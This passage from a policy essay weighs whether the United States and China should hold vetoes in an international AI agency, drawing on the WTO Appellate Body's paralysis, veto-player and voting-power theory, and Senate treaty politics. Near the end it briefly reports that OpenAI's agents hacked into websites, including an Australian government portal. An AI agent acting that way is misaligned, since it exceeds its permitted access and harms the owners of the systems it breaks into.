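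Appointments to the Appellate Body, however, need positive consensus. The body should have seven members, who serve four-year terms, and three of them hear each appeal. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), explains that the WTO's members need a consensus even to start looking for candidates. Any one WTO member can therefore keep a seat empty.

The United States used its power over appointments to disable the system of automatic rulings:

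1. In 2016 it blocked a second term for one Appellate Body member, and from 2017 it blocked the selection of new ones. The remaining members' terms ran out one after another.
2. On 10 December 2019 two more terms expired. This left one member, too few to hear an appeal, as *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) records. The last member's term ended in late 2020.
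3. Under the WTO's rules, members cannot adopt a panel's ruling until any appeal is over.
4. A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal, knowing that nobody will hear the case. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

The negative consensus rule is still in force, but an appealed ruling never reaches a vote. The losing country has in effect regained the veto it lost in 1995.

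### The American objections

The member the United States blocked in 2016 was Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor. American officials openly objected to him because of rulings he had joined, which is better evidence of pressure on judges than anything in the record of the Secretaries-General.

The United States says that the Appellate Body exceeded its authority by creating rights and obligations governments had never agreed to. In October 2026 it told WTO members that it had identified 56 examples of this between 2000 and 2019. It also complained that the body missed its 90-day deadline for appeals and let its own members finish cases after their terms had expired. The Appellate Body defended this last practice in a note, as Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO Appellate Body defends actions at root of vacancy impasse* reported. The practice was part of the body's own working procedures, though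 the treaty does not mention it.

Other governments shared some of these complaints. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador drafted a decision that would have restated the limits on the Appellate Body and restricted members' work after their terms expired. The United States rejected it, saying that the body had ignored the existing rules and might ignore new ones. This is a fair point, but it is hard to know what would satisfy the United States, which has kept up the block under presidents of both parties and has not said exactly which changes would end it.

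At the meeting on 24 November, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused. The proposal would easily have passed by majority vote. Some trade lawyers have argued that the WTO's general voting rules allow members to hold such a vote, but governments have never tried. They may doubt that it would be legal, or fear that the United States would leave the WTO.

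### Appeals into the void

Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, counts more than thirty panel rulings that a party has appealed into the void. In September, the head of the WTO's legal division put the number at 25 (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). The lower figure may leave out appeals that ended in a settlement.

The United States has made several of these appeals itself, including one in a case that China brought. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled for China against tax credits that rewarded American clean-energy projects for using American materials. The United States had not denied that the credits broke the ordinary rules, but had argued that they protected public morals. On 23 February it appealed the ruling to the body it had emptied by blocking appointments.

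According to Naidu, developing countries account for more than half of these appeals. One of them is China, which in 2023 appealed a ruling that the United States had won over Chinese retaliatory tariffs. The United States has filed 124 complaints at the WTO, more than any other member, so it has also given up much of its power to enforce the rules against others, a loss that American governments evidently consider worthwhile.

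The system still works in part. Between the start of the paralysis and October 2026, members filed 55 new cases, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Many losing countries choose not to appeal, and others settle. Even a working Appellate Body could not force a large economy to comply. The winner's main remedy is to raise its own tariffs, which, as Naidu points out, does little for a small country in a dispute with the United States.

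### The interim arrangement

In 2020 a group of WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members commit in advance to send appeals to arbitrators drawn at random from an agreed pool of ten. By September 2026 the arrangement had 62 members, accounting for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. They include China, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, and the European Union and its member states.

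The United States and India have stayed out of the arrangement. The United States says it repeats the Appellate Body's overreach, while India objects that a group of willing states undermines the WTO's consensus, as *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* explains. Arbitration is mandatory only when both sides belong to the arrangement. In any other dispute, the loser can still appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* points out.

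If an American block left an AI agency without inspectors, willing countries could try the same remedy by setting up their own inspectorate and opening their data centres to it. But this would help much less with AI than with trade, because the United States would stay outside and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

### Filling posts in an AI agency

A veto over appointments is dangerous mainly when blocking a candidate leaves the post empty. An AI agency's treaty could prevent this in several ways, each of which would take something different away from the United States and China. The choice among them would matter just as much under the draft treaty for a council of the two countries, if both had to agree on a director.

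The treaty could let the director stay until a successor takes office. Neither country could then empty the post by vetoing every candidate, but a country that liked the incumbent could keep them there indefinitely by vetoing every successor. Limiting the extension to perhaps a year would reduce this problem, although the treaty would then need another rule for when the year ran out. The extension should also be written into the treaty itself. The WTO's Appellate Body relied on its own procedures to let members finish their cases after their terms ended, which gave the United States a grievance.

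**The members vote after a deadline.** Each country might have a veto for the first three months, after which two thirds of the members could appoint a director over its objection. This option weakens the veto the most, since members who were confident of two thirds could just wait for the deadline. In the simple model of joining, the deadline raises *p*, the chance of being outvoted, and a government that had insisted on a veto would probably refuse. Lie's experience also suggests that one of the two governments might be unwilling to talk to a director appointed this way.

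**The agency draws inspectors from an agreed list.** The United States and China would approve the names in advance, and the agency would choose among them at random for each inspection. A government could still keep out people it distrusted, but it could not wait to see which data centre was under suspicion and then object to the inspector. If the members nominated 80 people and the two countries could each strike out 20, at least 40 would remain. The treaty would have to set a date for renewing the list and keep the old one in force until then, or either country could block the renewal instead. It should also prevent a host government from rejecting inspectors later, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors working there.

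Striking out names could work for the director too. A committee might put forward five candidates, the United States and China could each strike out one, and the members would choose among the rest by majority. Each government could keep out the candidate it feared most, but even together they could not leave the post empty. Limiting the director to one term would complement this, because neither government could then threaten to block a second.

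The treaty should also specify what happens to the agency's work if a post falls vacant anyway. If a member could appeal against an inspector's finding, the finding might take effect automatically unless someone heard the appeal within, say, 60 days. An accused government would then have a reason to help fill the appeal panel. WTO members held a session on a related idea, making panel rulings final, in October 2026.

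## What does theory say about trading participation against paralysis?

A rule that makes it harder to outvote a country also makes it harder for an agency to decide anything. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), mainly in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, which is online at Econlib. They wrote about citizens choosing a constitution, but much of their reasoning also applies to states choosing an agency's rules.

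They distinguish two costs that a member should expect from any voting rule:

- **External costs** are the harm from decisions that others take against the member's interests. These costs fall as the number of members who must agree rises. They reach zero under unanimity, because no member would consent to its own harm.
- **Decision costs** are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of agreements that never happen. These rise with the number who must agree, and rise steeply near unanimity.

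The steep rise comes from hold-outs. If 26 votes out of 50 are enough and one member demands too much for its vote, the others can seek another member's vote instead. If all 50 must agree, each member can demand most of the gain in return for its vote. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring owners can block a change in how someone may use land. Winning over 80% of the owners is much easier than winning over all of them.

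The best voting rule for a member is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs, and it varies with the kind of decision. Simple majority has no special status. If a decision could severely harm a member, that member's external costs stay high until the rule is close to unanimity, and the member may prefer no collective action to any looser rule. This is close to premise 2 of the argument for a veto, that neither the United States nor China will join a body that can outvote it on vital matters.

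Buchanan and Tullock's rules specify how many members must agree, but not which ones. A veto for two named states protects those two from decisions they oppose, but leaves the other members exposed. It also means that only two members can hold out against a proposal and block it alone. Suppose each of 50 members has a 90% chance of favouring a proposal, independently of the rest. The proposal passes about once in 200 times under unanimity, and about 81% of the time under majority voting with two vetoes. The 81% figure is probably too high, since the United States and China are more likely to disagree than most pairs of countries.

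The theory also assumes that members choose the rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that the theory has little relevance where one group is clearly dominant from the start. The United States and China know they have the leading AI developers, so the theory cannot show that the other members would agree to give them a veto.

### Which compute limits could pass?

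The political scientist George Tsebelis offers a way to work out which decisions would get stuck. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), a veto player is any person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The "winset" is the set of policies that can defeat the existing one. Adding a veto player can remove policies from this set but can't add any.

Suppose an agency caps the number of calculations in a single training run, and states the cap as a power of ten, so 26 means 10²⁶ calculations and 27 means ten times as many. The United States would like a cap of 27 and China 26. Without a cap, developers would go up to 28. Each country prefers the option nearer to its ideal, and accepts a proposal that is as near as the alternative. The numbers are invented, and either country could be the stricter one.

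If the default is 28, the United States is one step from its ideal of 27, so it accepts anything within one step of 27. China is two steps from its ideal of 26, so it accepts anything within two steps of 26. The table shows the results for several defaults.

| Default | United States accepts | China accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 26 to 28 | 24 to 28 | 26 to 28 |
| 27 | Only 27 | 25 to 27 | No change |
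| 26.5 | 26.5 to 27.5 | 25.5 to 26.5 | No change |
| 26 | 26 to 28 | Only 26 | No change |
| 25 | 25 to 29 | 25 to 27 | 25 to 27 |

If the default cap is between 26 and 27, no change can pass, because China vetoes any increase and the United States vetoes any decrease. Adding a third veto player whose ideal cap is 24 widens this range to 24–27, so the highest cap in the range is a thousand times the lowest instead of ten times. If the default is 28, the third player makes no difference, because it too would accept any cap from 26 to 28.

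A third veto player at 26.5 would not change the outcome, whatever the default. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". In France, for example, a president's power to refuse to sign government decrees matters little when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, but it mattered a lot when François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority and would not sign. Giving an American ally a veto as well might therefore block no additional decisions, provided the ally's position on every issue fell between the American and Chinese ones.

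The result also depends on who makes the proposal. If the default is 28, the United States could propose 27 and China would accept. If only China could make proposals, it could offer 26, which the United States would be barely willing to accept. The vetoes are the same in both cases, but the first cap is ten times the second.

### What the veto buys in this example

Suppose most other members want a cap of 24 and can set it by majority vote. For the United States, 24 is three steps from its ideal, while 28 is one step away. If staying out would mean no cap for anyone, it stays out. With a veto, it can never end up with a cap it likes less than 28, so this issue gives it no reason to refuse to join.

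The other members then get a cap of 26 at best, not the 24 they wanted. But they still gain if the United States would otherwise have stayed out, because the alternative would have been 28.

The United States could join without a veto if the majority wanted a cap of 26 or higher, or if a treaty clause barred any cap below 26. Such a clause is a small counterexample to premise 3, that only a veto removes the risk of being outvoted. It works because a single number describes the whole issue. Negotiators could not write a similar clause for a danger they had not foreseen.

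### When new evidence arrives

Suppose the cap is 26.5 and researchers then find dangerous abilities in much smaller models. If the American government's ideal cap drops to 25 and the Chinese government's to 24, both will accept any cap from 23.5 to 26.5, so the cap can be lowered.

A smaller shift might leave the cap unchanged. If the ideals drop to 26.7 and 25.7, both governments want a stricter cap than before, but neither can change the present one because 26.5 still lies between their ideals. They can agree to tighten it only if the evidence persuades the more permissive government that it is too loose. The evidence could also drive the two apart, for instance if one government saw a danger in the new models and the other saw a military advantage.

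Vetoes need not freeze a policy permanently. Tsebelis expects even very different veto players to replace an outdated policy once they all want to move in the same direction. The danger for an AI agency is delay, because the compute cap would weaken in the meantime, without any vote, as developers learned to build more capable models with the same compute.

### What the default protects

A veto only keeps the default outcome in place, so it can favour either developers or restriction, depending on which default the treaty sets. Tsebelis points out that whether people should like a system that resists change depends on whether they like the existing policy. He calls this a tautology but says he is surprised how often people ignore it.

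In the example, a starting cap of 26 or 27 would stay in place because both numbers fall in the locked range, so the drafters decide which one applies. A starting cap of 24 would not last, since both veto-holders would prefer 26 or 27 and could agree to raise it. Members that want a very strict cap therefore can't secure one by writing it into the treaty unless at least one veto-holder wants it too.

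Licences for individual training runs are different, because each government would like its own developers to train and its rival's to wait. If each can veto the other's licences, they might trade approvals or block everything. A complete block would restrict AI development more than either had intended. It would also preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead, which would give the other a reason to leave the agency.

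Drafters can reverse a default, as the WTO did when it adopted negative consensus, under which a ruling is adopted unless all members agree to reject it. The draft treaty for a council of the United States and China also has to choose a default. Drafters can also make a cap expire. In the example, each expiry would return the default to 28, where both governments would accept a new cap. But if the talks failed, there would be no cap, and the government making the proposal could exploit the other's fear of that outcome.

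Deadlock between veto-holders can also give the staff more power. Suppose the agency's inspectors changed how they counted calculations in a way that effectively raised the cap from 26.2 to 26.8. China would object, but the United States could veto any attempt to reverse the change. Tsebelis makes this argument about courts, which can interpret a law freely when the politicians who might overrule them disagree. This may help explain why the United States attacked the WTO's Appellate Body through appointments, since correcting a ruling it disliked would have required other members' agreement.

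### How much power does a veto give?

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power. In their model, as applied to the Security Council, members back a draft one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose support gives the draft enough votes to pass. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

A draft needs nine of the fifteen votes, including all five permanent members. An elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. Its chance of coming ninth is 1/15. The other fourteen members can form 3,003 different groups of eight, and 84 of these contain all five permanent members. The index is therefore:

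- for each elected member, 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.00186
- for all ten elected members together, about 0.0186
- for each permanent member, (1 − 0.0186)/5, or about 0.196

A permanent member thus has about 105 times the power of an elected one. In the eleven-member Council that existed until 1965, a permanent member's power was about 0.197 and an elected member's about 0.0022, so adding four elected seats hardly reduced the power of the five permanent members.

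In a 50-member AI agency that decides by simple majority and gives the United States and China vetoes, the same method assigns each of the two about 0.38 of the total voting power and each other member about 0.005. Without vetoes, every member would have 0.02.

These figures reflect the rules but not the politics. The index treats every order as equally likely, as if the United States were no more likely to side with Britain than with Russia. It gives Britain the same power as the United States, although Britain long ago stopped using its veto. It counts a permanent member's abstention as blocking the draft, although in practice it does not. It also leaves out the default, who writes the proposals and what a country could do outside the Council. Finally, a single number does not show that a permanent member can block any substantive decision alone but cannot pass one alone.

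### Acting outside the agency

Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, used game theory to study a superpower that can act alone or with an ally if the Council refuses. He found that this ability helps the superpower reach agreements that other members would otherwise veto, though these usually fall short of what it wants most. Uncertainty about whether it would act without the Council's approval can sometimes lead it to act alone.

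The compute example shows why. Suppose the cap is 26, so China vetoes any increase. The United States then threatens to leave with its allies, and everyone expects developers would go to 27.5 if it did. China now has to compare a higher cap with 27.5 instead of 26. Both governments would accept anything from 26.5 to 27.5, and China might well offer 26.5 to keep the United States in. China's veto protects it less than it seemed to, because the default is what the United States would do on its own.

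Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied Voeten's argument to Syria. The United States had threatened air strikes over the use of chemical weapons, then agreed with Russia on a plan to rid Syria of the weapons and take the matter to the Security Council. The case fits the argument, though Russia may have had other reasons to want its ally disarmed.

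Voeten's model has one superpower, while an AI agency would have two members with strong outside options. Either could threaten to leave, and a threat by one could make a threat by the other more credible.

### Voting when nobody can enforce the result

An agency could not force a great power to obey. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, asked which voting rules countries would follow without being forced. In their basic model, members vote repeatedly on whether to act together. The action works only if everyone takes part. If one member disobeys a decision, cooperation ends.

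They give an example with two members, which could be two countries considering a joint pause in training. A pause brings each country a benefit of 1 and costs it 0.5 if the timing is convenient or 1.2 if it is awkward. When the timing suits only one of them, a pause gives the two a combined net gain of 0.3, but the other country loses 0.2.

Suppose the timing is equally likely to be convenient or awkward for each country, independently of the other. If both have a veto, they pause one time in four, and each gains 0.125 per vote on average. If either can order a pause, they pause three times in four, and each gains 0.2. The vetoes therefore reduce each country's average gain by 0.075 per vote.

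But under the second rule a reluctant country can gain 0.2 by disobeying, so it will obey only if future cooperation is worth at least that much. Let δ be the value it puts on a gain at the next vote relative to the same gain now. Future cooperation is then worth 0.2 × δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 0.2 when δ is 0.5. If δ is lower, only the rule with vetoes works, because it never requires a country to act against its own interest.

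In a larger organisation, Maggi and Morelli find that raising the required majority does not improve compliance unless the rule becomes unanimity, because an outvoted member has the same reason to disobey whether the majority was narrow or large. Majority voting is easier to sustain where governments are stable, vote often and tend to agree. For a middle range of δ, the weight governments place on the future, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes decisions and majority voting for the rest. An AI agency might therefore use majority votes for technical standards and require more agreement for orders to halt.

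The model treats all members as equals, so it can only explain vetoes for everyone or for no one. Maggi and Morelli suggest that giving a veto only to powerful members might be best if those members have less to lose when the organisation breaks up, but they call this only an "initial intuition". Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, studied this question with a model in which voting weights can differ. In some cases the best weights resemble the distribution of voting power at the UN. Caro-Burnett also finds that, for many values of δ, only some countries should have any voting power.

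If this argument is right, the other members give up less than they seem to when they grant a veto over orders to halt, since a great power could disobey the order anyway. The argument does not apply to inspectors' findings, which need no enforcement.

### Do more veto players mean less change?

The evidence mostly supports Tsebelis, but it comes largely from national politics. His 1999 study of labour laws in Europe found that governments with more veto players passed fewer significant laws. The relationship was stronger in coalitions that needed every party's votes.

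In a 1991 study, the political scientist David Mayhew found no such effect in the United States. Congress passed about as many important laws when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. Tsebelis replies that the minority party can usually block bills in the Senate even under one-party control, because ending a filibuster takes 60 of 100 votes. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the result was known.

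He also cites the European Community, where custom had required unanimity in the Council of Ministers. After the Single European Act of 1987 expanded majority voting, governments adopted hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years. But they had all agreed on that goal in the same treaty, so some of the measures might have passed under unanimity too.

The Security Council offers a rough test of whether the distance between veto players' positions matters, separately from the number of players. The Council passed many more resolutions after the Cold War, when it still had five veto players but Moscow and Washington had moved closer together. This fits the theory, but the Council also took on more conflicts in those years, which may explain some of the increase.

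These counts of laws and resolutions can show how much a veto slows decisions, but not how many members would have refused to join without one. That gap matters for an AI agency because the United States or China could stay out of it, whereas a party that loses a vote in a national parliament usually cannot take its voters out of the country.

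## Would a veto bring the United States in?

The American record since 1945 is a reasonable test, because the United States has been able to join bodies that offered it strong, limited, or no blocking power. It has stayed out of at least one that offered nearly all the voting power it had asked for. This is partly because the Senate decides whether the country joins by treaty, while the president's delegate would cast the veto.

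### Two thirds of the Senate

Under the Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if "two thirds of the Senators present concur". If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. Neither party has held two thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a treaty on AI would need votes from both parties.

Senators can also attach conditions to a treaty. These may be reservations, like those of 1920, or understandings, which only state how the United States interprets the text. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting the Senate's conditions, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023). A simple majority can add a condition, according to a guide to Senate procedure from the government's printing office (GPO). So 51 senators could attach reservations that China would never accept, without voting against the AI treaty itself.

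The president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement. Its legal basis may be an ordinary law passed by both houses of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements. The United States joined the WTO under an ordinary law, and it joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without a new vote in Congress. No court has ruled that executive agreements can always replace treaties, and some scholars think arms control requires a treaty.

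Passing an ordinary law seems an easier way for the United States to join an AI agency than ratifying a treaty, since a law would need a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. The president probably could not give foreign inspectors the right to enter a private data centre in Texas just by signing an agreement. Even if the Senate approved a treaty, Congress might have to pass another law before American courts could enforce the inspections.

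Agreements made without Senate approval are also easy to leave. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris Agreement in 2016, Donald Trump took it out, Joe Biden took it back in, and Trump took it out again in January 2026.

### Blocking power and membership

| Body or treaty | American blocking power on offer | Senate vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF (1945) | Enough votes to block major decisions | 61–16, on an ordinary bill | Joined |
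| UN climate convention (1992) | Decisions by consensus, so any member can usually block | Approved without a roll call | Joined, but announced its departure in January 2026 |
| International Seabed Authority (1994) | A guaranteed Council seat, a veto over some decisions and a share in blocking others | None | Provisional member until 1998, then out |
| WTO (1994) | A veto over new rules and appointments, but not over rulings | 76–24, on an ordinary bill | Joined |
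| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | None over inspections | 74–26, with 28 conditions | Joined |
| International Criminal Court (1998) | None over individual cases | None | Stayed out |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1999) | A veto over amendments, but not over inspections | 48–51 | Stayed out |

Blocking power is at best a weak predictor of whether the United States joined an international body. It joined the UN, where it has a veto, but stayed out of the League of Nations, where it would have had a blocking vote. It joined the chemical weapons body without a veto. These cases are too few, and the treaties too different, to estimate how often the United States joins with or without a veto. The table also leaves out the many UN agencies that the United States joined even though they decide by majority.

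### The Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it in 1982, but President Reagan refused to sign the treaty, partly because other countries could outvote the United States. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's Council, and other countries could amend the mining rules without its consent. Reagan also objected to a duty to share mining technology and to the possibility that revenue would go to "national liberation movements".

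Other governments largely gave way in an agreement that the UN General Assembly (1994) adopted that July. It reserves a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Amendment* explains this wording as a way to give the United States a permanent seat without naming it. Because the date is fixed, the United States would keep its seat even if China's economy overtook its own. An AI treaty could similarly reserve seats for the two states with the most compute on the day it took effect.

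The agreement also put most of the Council's 36 members into four groups called chambers. Three have four members each, and the fourth consists of the developing countries among the other 24. An ordinary decision of substance needs two thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. The United States would sit in a chamber of four, so it could block a decision if two other members of that chamber joined it. The Nixon administration had proposed this type of voting in 1970, according to UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement gave U.S. Permanent seat in Council of international seabed authority*.

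The United States could block some decisions alone. The Council needs consensus to adopt mining rules or decide how to share out revenue, so the United States could have stopped payments to liberation movements. Big contributors also have seats on the finance committee, which also decides by consensus.

President Clinton sent the Convention and the new agreement to the Senate in October 1994. The United States meanwhile took part as a provisional member, and in 1996 the International Seabed Authority extended this status for two years. It lapsed in November 1998 because the Senate had not acted. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not hold hearings. Under later chairs the committee backed the treaty 19–0 in 2004 and 17–4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, the minimum needed to defeat the treaty.

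By then the opponents mostly had other objections. They disliked having to pay the Authority a share of revenue from oil and gas wells far offshore, and they feared lawsuits before international tribunals. An American vote on the Council could not remove the payments or the tribunals from the treaty. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law, bypassing the Authority.

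Three votes in a chamber of four are less than a veto, but that gap in voting power does not explain the opposition of 2012. The two-thirds rule explains more of it, since the treaty might well have passed if it had needed only a simple majority.

### The Criminal Court and the test ban

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. An early draft of its statute barred it from prosecuting in any situation that the Security Council was dealing with as a threat to peace, unless the Council agreed. Any permanent member could therefore have blocked such a case with its veto. The United States wanted the Council to keep this kind of control. Senator Jesse Helms warned in March 1998 that a treaty without a clear American veto would be "dead on arrival" in the Senate.

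The conference in Rome that July reversed the default, so the Court can proceed unless the Council passes a resolution asking it to wait for a year. The United States can veto such a resolution but cannot pass one alone, so its veto does not protect Americans. The United States voted against the statute, which passed by 120 votes to 7 with 21 abstentions. Clinton signed it at the end of 2000 but advised his successor not to send it to the Senate yet, and in 2002 George W. Bush's administration announced that the United States would not join.

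That summer the United States used its Security Council veto to get some of what it had failed to get in Rome. It blocked the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia until the Council asked the Court not to investigate or prosecute peacekeepers from non-member states for a year. The Council renewed the request in 2003. In 2004 the United States gave up on a second renewal because it could not get nine votes after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners in Iraq.

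Helms's warning is good evidence that some senators considered a veto necessary, but not that a veto would have been enough, since he also held up the seabed treaty after other countries had conceded so much voting power.

In October 1999 the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The vote fell 19 short of the two thirds required. Under the treaty, no country can veto an inspection, which needs 30 votes in a council of 51. But the senators who voted no mostly doubted that monitors could detect small secret tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. Giving every nuclear power a veto over inspections would have strengthened the first objection, because Russia and China could have kept inspectors away from their test sites.

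The treaty also cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including the United States and China. Each can therefore block the treaty by staying out, which is a stronger veto than any it would have as a member. An AI treaty that needed both countries' ratification before it applied to anyone would give each of them the same power.

### Conditions in place of a veto

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that conditions can win over two thirds of the Senate without a veto. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the treaty. One requires that any samples inspectors take in the United States stay there for analysis, and another concerns search warrants. Senators voted to strike out five more, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify.

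In 1998 Congress put the treaty into effect with a law that allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. So the United States gave itself a veto over inspections on its own soil after joining. It might do the same with an AI agency, whatever the agency's voting rules said, and China could cite the precedent.

An older condition also let the United States decide for itself when it applied. In 1946 the Senate voted 60 to 2 to let other countries sue the United States at the International Court of Justice, except over domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". Tom Connally, who had torn up a copy of the Charter at San Francisco, added those words, which allowed the government to end a case by declaring its subject domestic. However, acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction is reciprocal,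 so countries it sued could use the exception too. The United States sued Bulgaria for shooting down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board, and dropped the case in 1960 after Bulgaria invoked the exception.

Senator John Bricker wanted to limit treaties in general. His 1953 draft of a constitutional amendment would have barred any treaty that let an international organisation supervise or control matters essentially within American domestic jurisdiction. In February 1954 the Senate voted 60 to 31 for a milder version, one vote short of the two thirds it needed. That version would have required an act of Congress before an executive agreement could become domestic law. A veto in the organisation would not have satisfied Bricker, because a president would have controlled it and he distrusted what presidents might do with treaties.

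### What Washington says about AI

In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, and the country completed its exit from the World Health Organization. The 66 included the UN climate convention, where the United States could usually have blocked decisions it disliked. The United States has stayed in the Security Council and the IMF, where it has blocking power, but also in the International Atomic Energy Agency, where it has none.

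On 12 February the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate". She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the panel's members had not been chosen transparently.

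Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk. Kratsios added that Americans' own representatives would make their laws and that other countries should do the same. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said of global regulation that "we won't allow that to happen" (*‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

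A few days later, a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on the UN's role in AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States voted against it, as did Japan, Norway and Switzerland, while Canada called its objections mainly procedural. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42 abstentions and says the full Assembly would take up the text in December. The vote illustrates the risk in premise 2 of the argument for a veto, since a majority can outvote the United States even when its main allies agree with it.

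The administration prefers voluntary promises from domestic companies. At a White House meeting in early December, officials and AI firms discussed how to carry out the voluntary accord they had signed in September. The firms plan to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

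### Being outvoted or being governed

Lovelace's remark about authoritarian regimes is partly an objection to being outvoted. If the United States could block any decision, it would matter less that China or Russia could influence other members. But Kratsios objected to global regulation as such, and a veto would not remove that objection. The US vote against the scientific panel also suggests that its concern goes beyond being outvoted, because the panel only assesses evidence and makes no binding decisions.

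If an agency's treaty imposes no duties until the members vote for them, a supporter of the veto could reasonably answer that the agency is hardly a global regulator, because it cannot act without American consent. But if the treaty itself caps compute or requires states to admit inspectors, a veto would not lift those duties, just as it would not have lifted Article 10 of the League Covenant. The simple model of joining leaves out the burden of such duties. If *C* is that burden, a state joins only if *B* is at least *C* + *p* × *L*. A veto can reduce *p*, the chance of being outvoted, to zero, but it does not change *C*.

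The Trump administration appears to rate *C* high and *B*, the gain from restraining others, low. Trump says that the United States leads China "by a lot" and intends to keep its lead. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kratsios dismissed existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation" in 2025. A government that sees little danger and expects to win the race has little reason to accept common limits, even with a veto.

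These statements may also be partly a bargaining tactic. The same administration has started a dialogue with China, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The United States can't be outvoted in this dialogue, but the dialogue also has no authority over the United States, so it fits either explanation of the American position.

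### A later president, or a worse incident

An AI agency would take years to negotiate, and American policy could change in that time. It has already changed under Trump. CSIS notes that in his first term the United States endorsed international principles on AI in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under Biden it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI. In August 2025, with Trump back in office, the Assembly set up the scientific panel by consensus, but six months later the United States voted against appointing its members.

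In September 2026, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on testing AI, with technical means of verifying it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. All 17 were Democrats, and they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, as IANS reported in *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A pending bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would halt work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists. But Congress cannot make a president negotiate or ratify a treaty, and Senate approval of one would take 67 votes if all senators vote, 50 more than the 17 who signed the request.

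Incidents can change government policy faster than elections. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a hotline and agreed to stop nuclear tests above ground and under water, and the US Senate had approved the test treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty gave the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union a veto over amendments, but it created no agency. The AI incidents of 2026 have had a smaller effect so far. OpenAI's agents had already hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, when Trump spoke in Shenzhen, and he still ruled out global regulation.

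The seabed treaty shows that a supportive president may not be enough to bring the United States in. Clinton, Bush and Obama all supported it, but it never reached a vote in the full Senate. A new president might therefore prefer to join an AI agency under an ordinary law, but the next one could leave just as easily. A veto might be more useful at that point than at the start, because a hostile president could stay in and use it to block decisions, as the United States blocks appointments at the WTO. The other members might find that worse than a US withdrawal.

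## What would China ask for?

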